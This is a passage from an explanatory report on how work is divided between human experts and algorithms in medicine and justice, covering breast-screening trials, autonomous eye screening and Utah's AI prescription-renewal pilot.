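Another remedy is to change who judges first. In many public agencies, the system gives its assessment and an official then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with its ratings only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. (The 3.2% covers all ratings, so we can't tell from it how often officials accept a mistaken high one.) Showing officials the rating first risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees. Anchoring produces automation bias, the opposite of the radiologists' neglect.

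In their first experiment, Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness testimony. A supposed AI system gave the right answer in the first two cases and the wrong one in the third. Half the participants saw its assessment before giving their own judgement, and half saw it afterwards. Across this and a second experiment, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before judging. The researchers also cite two earlier studies with similar results. In one, by Green and Chen, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. They were most accurate when they made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's, and then made a final decision.

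Having experts judge a case before they see the algorithm's answer protects their first opinion, but they must still combine the two, which is where the radiologists went wrong. One group of them read each X-ray unaided before seeing the prediction, and the researchers found no sign that the order affected the quality of their diagnoses. The greater benefit may be that the institution then has two separate answers on record, which it can combine by a rule based on past cases instead of asking the expert to weigh them.

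### Withholding the output

For some tasks, it may be best not to show the expert the algorithm's answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is true for people who double count the information they share with the algorithm. The benefit of assistance is the value of what the algorithm adds to the expert's knowledge, minus the harm from misusing its answer. Both depend on the overlap, which is the share of the algorithm's information that the expert already has.

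With little overlap, assistance helps even when the algorithm is weak. With moderate overlap, the institution should withhold a weak algorithm's output, which does more harm than good, but show a stronger one's. With high overlap, assistance is never the best choice, so the expert should decide alone until the algorithm is good enough to take over. In all three cases, full automation eventually becomes the best choice if algorithms keep improving and people never learn to use them better. Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as algorithms improve, provided that new versions draw on the same sources. A hospital could then estimate overlap once for a task and expect the estimate to hold through several generations of software.

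Withholding the algorithm's answer can lead to worse decisions when the algorithm and the expert have different information. Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 200, and doctors treat it when the probability is above 50%. An algorithm finds a pattern in the laboratory results that raises the odds 20-fold, and a doctor separately notices a symptom that does the same. Either sign alone gives odds of 1 to 10, or 9%, which is too low to treat. Together they give odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the algorithm and the doctor don't share these findings, the patient goes untreated whichever of them decides.

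### Separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, and Topol argue in a 2025 editorial that radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves, and that hospitals should give AI and radiologists separate jobs. RSNA describes three versions of this. In the first, AI does the early work, such as gathering relevant facts from the patient's records, and the radiologist interprets the scan. In the second, the radiologist interprets the scan first, then AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. In the third, AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest. A hospital could switch between versions, for example by having AI review chest X-rays first overnight and having doctors go first when they are teaching.

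The radiology experiment supports the third version most directly, provided that few cases are shared. It also gives some support to the first, because clinical history was the only addition that made radiologists more accurate, and in a busy hospital they may not have time to search for it. An AI system that finds the history gives them new facts about the patient, whereas a prediction from the X-ray partly repeats what they can already see. But a summary that omits the crucial fact could mislead a radiologist who doesn't open the full record.

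Nobody has yet tested these roles thoroughly. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, working time and what happens to patients. Among the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, only three assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, these combinations beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true figure could range from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87.

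## What happened when breast screening programmes divided the reading?

Researchers have used old records, or experiments in which no patient's care depended on the answer, to test most ways of dividing decisions. Breast screening is the largest exception. Since 2021, programmes in Sweden, Germany and Spain have let an algorithm influence how radiologists read real mammograms (breast X-rays). The Swedish programme did so in a randomised trial that tracked cancers for two years after screening. In these studies, researchers could observe how radiologists behave under a new division of work, which they have to assume in simulations like CoDoC's.

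### Double reading and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, but a shortage of breast radiologists makes this hard to sustain. In Germany, two radiologists read the images independently, and if either sees something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The Berlin software company Vara says that around 97% of screening mammograms are normal, so radiologists spend most of this effort confirming normal results.

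Even two radiologists miss many cancers. Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Further tests soon reveal false positives, but a missed cancer stays unknown until the disease comes to light in some other way. A cancer found after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled round is called an interval cancer. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than others, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

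The number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, is a better measure of how well a screening method works than the number of cancers found at screening. An algorithm can raise the number found at screening by detecting slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. But if it helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should appear between rounds. Interval cancers can't fall to zero, because some only become visible after the mammogram.

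### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to screening with an algorithm or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that software called Transpara gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. The scale was designed so that about a tenth of mammograms would receive each score. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

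The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the images themselves before switching the marks on. They were also told to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

A radiologist therefore read every scan, and the algorithm determined how much human attention each case received. The researchers call this procedure triage, but it differs from the kind that Raghu and colleagues studied, in which the algorithm can decide a case alone.

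| | With the algorithm (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With the algorithm, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, and false alarms barely increased. The rise in cancers found is too large to explain by chance.

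The result for interval cancers, the trial's main outcome, is less clear. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report a rate 12% lower with the algorithm, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten. The researchers had designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is no more than a set margin worse than the old one, and had chosen a margin of 20% in advance. The data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed, though not by much. That range is equivalent to between about 62 fewer and 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

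The difference in sensitivity was significant. With the algorithm, radiologists found 338 (80.5%) of the 420 cancers that came to light either at screening or between rounds. But if the algorithm had prevented no interval cancers, and both groups had had 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, because finding extra cancers at screening raises it whether or not those cancers are dangerous.

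Radiologists using the algorithm found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared before the next round. Some of the other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found at that round, two years later. Others might never have caused symptoms, and chance probably explains a few. If radiologists find fewer cancers at the next round among the women screened with the algorithm, early detection will be the most likely explanation. Encouragingly, the algorithm group has so far had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 compared with 89), large (38 compared with 48) or of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59), but the researchers did not test these differences for significance.

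We also can't tell from the trial which part of the procedure led radiologists to find more cancers, because it tested together the division of readings, the visible scores, the marks and the instruction to recall women at the highest risk. Removing the second reader from most scans is unlikely to have increased detection by itself, so the gain presumably came from the help that radiologists got with suspicious scans. A programme that divided the readings in the same way but left out the marks might save as much work but find fewer cancers.

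This success seems to conflict with the experiments in which seeing an algorithm's answer failed to help radiologists. But MASAI's radiologists knew which group each woman was in and may have read more attentively when trying out the new system. The trial didn't test the algorithm alone, so it can't show whether combining it with radiologists worked better. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the trial was limited to one country, one algorithm, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced readers. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless started to introduce the method, according to Lund University.

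### Replacing one of the two readers

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used the algorithm as an independent reader. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening* reports that the study included 55,000 women. Two radiologists and the algorithm read each mammogram, and the radiologists did not see the algorithm's result. A mammogram went to a consensus discussion if a radiologist selected it or the algorithm gave it a high enough risk score. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found.

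*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus the algorithm found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the algorithm alone found 2% fewer. Either difference could be due to chance, but both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. Recalls fell by 4% with one radiologist and the algorithm. The senior researcher, Fredrik Strand, told AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". However, the result for the algorithm alone doesn't support full automation, because radiologists still decided whom to recall in the consensus discussion.

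The study also can't compare interval cancers across combinations of readings. Every woman had all three readings, and doctors treated any cancer found through one of them, so nobody can know which of those cancers would have surfaced later under a different combination.

Britain is now testing whether an algorithm can replace the second reader, in a randomised trial called EDITH. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that the trial would involve nearly 700,000 women and test five AI systems. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women at about 30 centres, with enrolment due to run from May 2026 to November 2028. Each clinic is randomly assigned one of three arrangements each day. The first is ordinary double reading. In the second, one expert reads the mammogram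 and the algorithm acts as the second reader. The third resembles MASAI, with one expert reading low-risk scans and two reading high-risk scans.

A person will still read every mammogram in EDITH, and other experts will settle disagreements. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) tells women that they may opt out and that AI could lead to more recalls. Because EDITH tests both ways of using the algorithm, it could show which works better in Britain, which separate studies in different countries can't do. But the researchers will do the first analysis before they have counted the interval cancers, which will take about three more years.

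### Scans that no radiologist reads

None of these arrangements leaves a scan to the algorithm alone, but PRAIM, a German study reported by Eisemann and colleagues, comes closer. It covered 461,818 women at 12 sites and used software from Vara, which funded the study, as MedTech Dive notes. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for the 1.5% that looked most suspicious. If a radiologist was about to clear one of these, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to look again.

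Radiologists in PRAIM chose whether to use Vara's viewer for each mammogram, so the study was not randomised. A mammogram counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. Some radiologists used it for mammograms tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the difficult ones, partly because the old software had better zoom tools. As a result, the AI group contained a higher proportion of healthy women. The researchers had to drop their planned analysis and correct for who read each scan and how the algorithm had tagged it. Before the correction, cancer detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other. Afterwards they were 6.7 and 5.7, a difference of 17.6%, with no significant change in recalls. The researchers checked the correction in several ways and got similar results, but the size of the benefit still depends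 on the correction.

The safety net gives more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one cancer for every 11 alerts. Without the alerts, they would have cleared the recalled women. They rejected the other 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, and the AI group would still have found 16.7% more cancers than the comparison group. Radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms tagged as normal.

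That figure probably understates the cancers in this group, because it counts only those the radiologists found. They typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on one without a tag. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms tagged as normal, while radiologists in the comparison group found 2.3 per 10,000 among mammograms the software also classed as normal. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, which would be automation bias, but the self-selection in this study could also explain the gap. Until the researchers report interval cancers, they can't say how many cancers radiologists missed in mammograms tagged as normal.

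A trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested a strategy that left low-risk mammograms unread by radiologists. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the study, in which researchers applied two strategies to each of 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The other used the same version of Transpara as MASAI and the same boundary for low risk, a score of 7. One radiologist read the low-risk scans in Sweden, but in Córdoba the software reported them as normal by itself, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest.

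The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 under double reading. Its 228 included 54 that double reading missed, but it also missed 24 that double reading found. Of those 24, 11 had low risk scores, so no radiologist would have looked at them under the AI strategy. Radiologists reading with AI support missed the other 13, which had higher scores.

Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5% of women, or by about 220 in total. This relative increase of 14.8% was well over the researchers' limit of 5%, so the strategy failed the trial's test on recalls. Like ScreenTrustCAD, the trial could not compare interval cancers, because both strategies covered the same women.

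### Vara's certificate

On 2 September 2026, Vara announced that its software had received European certification to report clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The company's press release, VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), calls the software the first breast AI anywhere to receive such a certificate. At least one radiologist must still read each of the remaining mammograms. The certificate covers only organised screening programmes, so a hospital can't use the software in this way for a woman who has found a lump.

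The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that the main published evidence, PRAIM, tested a different arrangement, with two radiologists reading every scan. The calculation that left out the normal scans is relevant, but the researchers did it after the study, using cancers that radiologists had found. The Córdoba trial gives some independent support for the general approach, though it used another company's software. Vara has not named the body that assessed its product. The company doesn't expect programmes to adopt the new mode immediately, and national guidelines will determine whether they can.

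Vara attributes the certification largely to a monitoring system called ATMON, which tracks changes in equipment, daily performance signals, and rates of recall and cancer detection at each site. If these move outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading everything. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* shows why such monitoring is needed. Researchers ran Google's mammography software at 12 British sites without letting it affect care, and found that the mix of scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold.

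Monitoring can catch a sudden change in scores within days, but it will be much slower to detect a rise in missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and normally finds 120 cancers. Chance alone will often move that total by 20 in either direction. If the software began to miss ten more cancers a year among the unread scans, the site would find 110, which would look like an ordinary year. Having radiologists check a random sample of the unread scans would not help much, because at PRAIM's rate they would have to read several thousand to find one cancer. A programme would need to link its records to a cancer registry and wait for the interval cancers to appear.

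### Setting the threshold

A programme that leaves some mammograms unread must choose the risk score below which the algorithm decides alone. A higher threshold saves more reading but leaves more cancers among the unread scans. The table shows this trade-off in four studies, counting only cancers that radiologists found at screening. The first Norwegian row comes from *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*. The second comes from a newer study that Yao and Chae (2026) discuss in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. That study used tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a three-dimensional image.

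| Study | Scans left unread | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, ordinary mammograms | 54% | 15 of 949 (1.6%) |
| Norway, tomosynthesis | About 70% | 2.7% |
| Germany, PRAIM | 56.7% | 45 of 2,881 (1.6%) |
| Spain, Córdoba | 63.6% | 11 of 198 (5.6%) |

Only the Córdoba screening strategy left scans unread in practice; the other rows are calculations from scans that radiologists had read. The studies also used different software, machines and populations, and some of the counts are small, so a programme can't use this table to work out its own trade-off. In Córdoba, nine of the 11 cancers in the low-risk group were in tomosynthesis scans, although fewer than half of the women had tomosynthesis. A programme with both types of machine might need a different threshold for each.

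Local differences also affect how much work a threshold saves. Transpara's scale should give about 70% of mammograms a score of 7 or lower, but in Córdoba only 63.6% scored that low. A programme should therefore run the software on its own recent scans before choosing a threshold.

The first Norwegian study also found that 74 of 305 interval cancers would have been among the unread scans. Radiologists had already missed these cancers, so leaving the scans unread would not have made the results worse. However, a low score does not guarantee that a woman is free of cancer.

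### How many missed cancers are acceptable?

PRAIM allows a rough estimate of how much radiologist time and how many recalls it takes to find a cancer among the scans that the algorithm classifies as normal. Across both groups, radiologists examined 262,055 of these scans and found 45 cancers. Because two radiologists read each scan, that is one cancer for every 11,600 readings. Readers in the AI group took 39 seconds per reading on average, though a few slow readings pull this well above the typical 16. At that average, each cancer took about 126 hours of radiologists' time to find. Reading these scans also led to 68 recalls for each cancer found, compared with fewer than seven in the study as a whole.

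A programme might reasonably decide to stop reading such scans. The case is strongest if radiologists spend the time saved on women who are more likely to have cancer, as Raghu and colleagues proposed for eye photographs. But the programme would then miss some cancers that a radiologist would have seen. Finding more cancers overall, as Córdoba did, doesn't help the women whose cancers only the old method would have found. The programme could count only the net change or set a separate limit on cancers among unread scans. Córdoba's result looks better by the first standard than by the second.

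Recalls need a limit as well. EDITH's researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and accept no more than two extra recalls. MASAI's results, at 1.4 extra cancers and 1.5 extra recalls per 1,000, would meet both criteria if we ignore the uncertainty in the figures. The Córdoba strategy found one extra cancer per 1,000 but caused seven extra recalls. A radiologist or a patient might still think that exchange worthwhile, and we can't settle whether it is with statistics.

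### What to make of the extra cancers

The programme must also decide how far to count extra detections as a benefit. The main concern is ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Only some of these cases would become invasive, and doctors often can't tell which. Finding a case that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary treatment.

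The studies differ on how many of the extra cancers detected were of this kind. In MASAI, 23 of the 76 additional cancers were in situ. About half of this increase was in high-grade cases, the type more likely to become dangerous, and low-grade cases did not increase. PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women. In situ cancers made up about 60% of that increase, and the rise in invasive cancers could have been due to chance. PRAIM's AI group also had more of the slowest-growing invasive cancers and fewer of the fastest-growing ones. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, considers that MASAI's extra detections suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is reasonable for MASAI, where most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, but PRAIM's results give less support for it.

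Programmes have some control over this. They could set a higher threshold for alerts about the tiny calcium deposits that often indicate in situ disease than for alerts about solid lumps, or offer monitoring instead of immediate surgery for low-grade cases. They could also record which cancers doctors found only because of the algorithm and follow those patients separately. The 204 cancers found through PRAIM's safety net already form such a group, and 61 of them were in situ.

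### Countries with a single reader

Most of these savings come from removing a second reading. MASAI's radiologists did about 1.15 readings per woman with the algorithm, compared with 2.07 without it. In the United States and some other countries, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so copying MASAI's procedure exactly would give radiologists there about 15% more to read.

False alarms could also cause more trouble where a radiologist works alone, because there is no consensus meeting to filter out the algorithm's mistakes. In PRAIM, consensus meetings considered 54,337 women whom a first reading had flagged, and nearly two thirds of them were not recalled (19,330 were). The same threshold would also do different amounts of harm depending on how often women are screened, since a missed cancer can grow for longer in Britain, which screens every three years, than in a country with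 yearly mammograms.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also covers AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national single-reading programme. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, and recalls did not change significantly. The review combined this study with MASAI and ScreenTrustCAD and calculated an average increase in detection of 13%, but advised against using that figure because the three studies addressed different questions. AI-STREAM suggests that an algorithm can help a lone radiologist find more cancers, but it doesn't show how to reduce the radiologist's work. To do that, a single-reading country would have to leave some mammograms unread by a radiologist, and no study described here has yet reported how many interval cancers would follow.

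## When is full automation the better choice?

Keeping a human expert involved carries risks, as full automation does. Experts take time, cost money and sometimes replace an algorithm's right answer with a wrong one. An institution with a well-tested algorithm should therefore be able to say what the expert contributes to each type of case.

### Conditions for removing the expert

An expert is unnecessary if nothing they know would change the decision. This was nearly true for two of the tuberculosis systems in the CoDoC study, where deferring cases to radiologists gained almost nothing. A hospital can use past cases to learn whether it needs an expert only if the experts in those cases had the information they would have in practice. If they saw only an X-ray, the hospital can't tell how well a doctor who also talks to the patient would do.

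An expert may also know something useful and still do harm overall, as some of the bail judges who overruled a risk score probably did. If an expert's changes to the algorithm's decisions add more errors than they remove, the institution will make fewer errors without the expert. But it will also lose the good changes, so it should first try to give the algorithm the facts the expert based them on.

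Delay can justify automation even when the expert is more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew a blood-pressure drug. Software would wrongly renew 10 of the prescriptions and a doctor only 4. But patients have to wait for the doctor, and 100 of them run out of pills and go without for an average of two weeks. The doctor prevents six wrong renewals, but patients spend a total of 200 weeks without treatment, or about 33 weeks for each wrong renewal prevented. The software is the better choice unless a wrong renewal does more harm than 33 weeks without the drug. If the average gap were only two days, that figure would fall to about five weeks.

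A fair comparison also has to include other ways of avoiding the delay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that Utah pharmacists can already give patients an emergency refill, often for 30 days, without the prescriber's approval. A patient with a 30-day supply loses nothing by waiting two weeks for a doctor, so the doctor's greater accuracy would make the doctor the better choice. The argument that automation avoids delay is strongest for people who would otherwise get no decision at all.

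### Eye screening without a doctor

Many people with diabetes never have the yearly eye examination that medical societies recommend. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the eye without a doctor reading them. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports during the visit whether the patient needs a specialist.

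The FDA based its decision on a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at primary care clinics. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. The true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 81.8%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of patients. Graders at a specialist centre set a demanding reference standard using wide-angle stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, so it could include swelling that the agreed grades in the Raghu study might miss.

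About 24% of the participants had disease that needed a referral. If 1,000 similar patients came for screening, the software would fail to read about 39 of them, flag 267 and clear 694, about 29 of whom would have the disease. A careful specialist who saw every patient would find most of those 29, but few clinics can send everyone to one.

The important comparison is therefore between a slightly worse examination and no examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which autonomous screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their eye examination to 100%. If everyone is examined with a sensitivity of 87.2%, even a specialist who never missed a case would find more disease only if more than 87.2% of patients turned up.

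An examination protects sight only if patients with disease then see a specialist. Part of the gain presumably comes from taking the photograph at an appointment the patient already attends, which a clinic can also do with a human grader. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* reports that clinics have had varying success sending photographs to remote graders. Software gives a result immediately, so staff can arrange the referral before the patient goes home.

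Developers have continued to test such systems on patients before clinics rely on them. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of a newer product, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients. Most of the researchers work for the product's manufacturer.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

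Utah took a different route by waiving some of its rules while a company tests its product on the public. In January 2026 it became the first US state to allow AI to renew prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives, asthma inhalers, blood thinners and vitamins. Doctronic's software may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed it. The software may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

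The state's memorandum adds that the list leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memorandum mentions that kidney tests matter for people who take it.

A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national record of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal.

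A doctor takes over if the pharmacy record shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict or suggest a complication, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer a renewal to one. When an Axios reporter tried to refill a normally eligible prescription that they had recently refilled, the software refused and transferred them to a video consultation. If the software cannot verify a person's identity or label, that person gets only an email address for technical support.

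The agreement reduces human checking in three phases. Doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ on the details. Axios reported 250 reviews for each class of drug, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a 10% sample.

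Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The table converts the published percentages into cases per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 655 |
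| First doctor wanted more information, but a second approved the renewal | about 43 |
| Neither doctor approved the renewal | about 22 |
| Software handed the case over and the doctor agreed | 193 |
| Software handed the case over and the doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

At least one doctor approved 97% of the renewals that Doctronic's software recommended, but that figure is biased in the software's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. The State of Utah makes a fairer comparison in a presentation on the early data, reporting that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other.

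The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about something, they might not have noticed. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit yet. These results are encouraging, but a doctor approved every renewal, so they can't show what happens without that approval.

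### Does a doctor know more than the pharmacy record?

The strongest objection to the Utah pilot is that a doctor with the patient's records may know something that changes the decision. Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not whether her kidneys are failing, whether she is pregnant or whether a hospital told her last week to stop taking the drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concedes that such information matters most in managing chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

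The office replies that many ordinary renewals are made with no more information. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests with little review of each, and telehealth services renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Without the software, they may face a long wait or get no drug at all. The office therefore decided not to require access to health records. It recommended that Doctronic offer to retrieve them or arrange a free video appointment, and record the reason if a patient declines.

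This reply is reasonable for a patient without a doctor, but weaker for someone whose doctor would have checked the latest blood test and who chooses the software because it is quicker. Comparing the average results of the software and existing care would combine both groups of patients.

The state handled some of the most dangerous cases with rules for specific drugs. In May 2026, the office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list and asking patients about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots. A patient who reported any warning sign would go to a doctor. The state later reported that one drug had been removed from the list.

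Removing the doctor also leaves open who is liable for a mistake. The office found that Doctronic's terms of service said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The maker of IDx-DR, however, accepts liability by contract.

Doctors' organisations remain wary. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement too late, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) answered that a physician was still reviewing every refill. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought FDA permission.

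Utah has since gone further, approving three new pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Software from Nolla Health will write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Starting a treatment is a harder decision than continuing one, because no doctor has already judged that the drug suits the patient.

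### A language model that diagnoses alone

To decide on a first treatment, software also has to work out what is wrong. Language models can hold a conversation with a patient and now attempt this. A test based on written cases, or vignettes, is easier than diagnosis in a clinic because whoever wrote the case has already chosen the relevant facts. With a real patient, the model has to ask the right questions and cope with vague or mistaken answers.

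Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study of real patients whose authors include the company's two founders. Doctronic's chatbot gathers information by questioning the patient, who can then choose to see a doctor. The study compared the software with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care video or telephone consultations. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%.

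The diagnoses differed in about 95 consultations, but the treatment plans differed in only about four. This matters to the case for automation because, in most of the 95, a second opinion on the diagnosis would not have changed what the patient was told to do. When experts reviewed the consultations with different diagnoses, they judged the software better in 36.1%. In the rest, they judged the clinician better or called it a tie.

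Agreement is a weak measure of accuracy, however, because it hides any mistake that the software and the clinician both made. Neither could examine the patient in person, so they may often have missed the same things. If the clinicians had also read the chatbot's conclusions beforehand, anchoring could explain some of the agreement. The study is reasonable evidence that the software can match a remote consultation for minor complaints. A hospital would need to compare it with doctors who examine their patients, and follow those patients up, before letting it diagnose alone. (The trial in which radiologists used GPT-4 doesn't fill this gap, because a radiologist made every final diagnosis.)

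### How much work is left for people

Calling these systems "fully" automated is misleading, because each of them triages cases, and the share left to people is not always small. If clinics refer the patients whose photographs the software can't read, nearly a third of people like those in the pivotal retinal trial would still be sent to a person. Utah's software hands over 28% of requests. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) says that Vara's mammography software can report normal scans alone in 32 European countries. The software leaves all other scans to radiologists.

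In all three, the software acts alone only when it gives the answer most people hope for, such as a healthy eye or a renewed prescription. This makes automation easier to accept, since few people contest good news. It also means no doctor sees the cases with the most dangerous mistakes, which are missed diseases and harmful renewals.

### Rare disasters

Afroogh and colleagues argue that humans should stay involved in high-risk decisions even when AI is better on average, because a human may catch rare errors with terrible consequences. They include dispensing medication among the tasks that need strict human oversight, even though it is a simple task.

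Early trials reveal little about such errors. If none of the first 250 patients in a pilot came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%. After 1,250 patients without serious harm, it could still be as high as about 0.24%, or 240 people in every 100,000.

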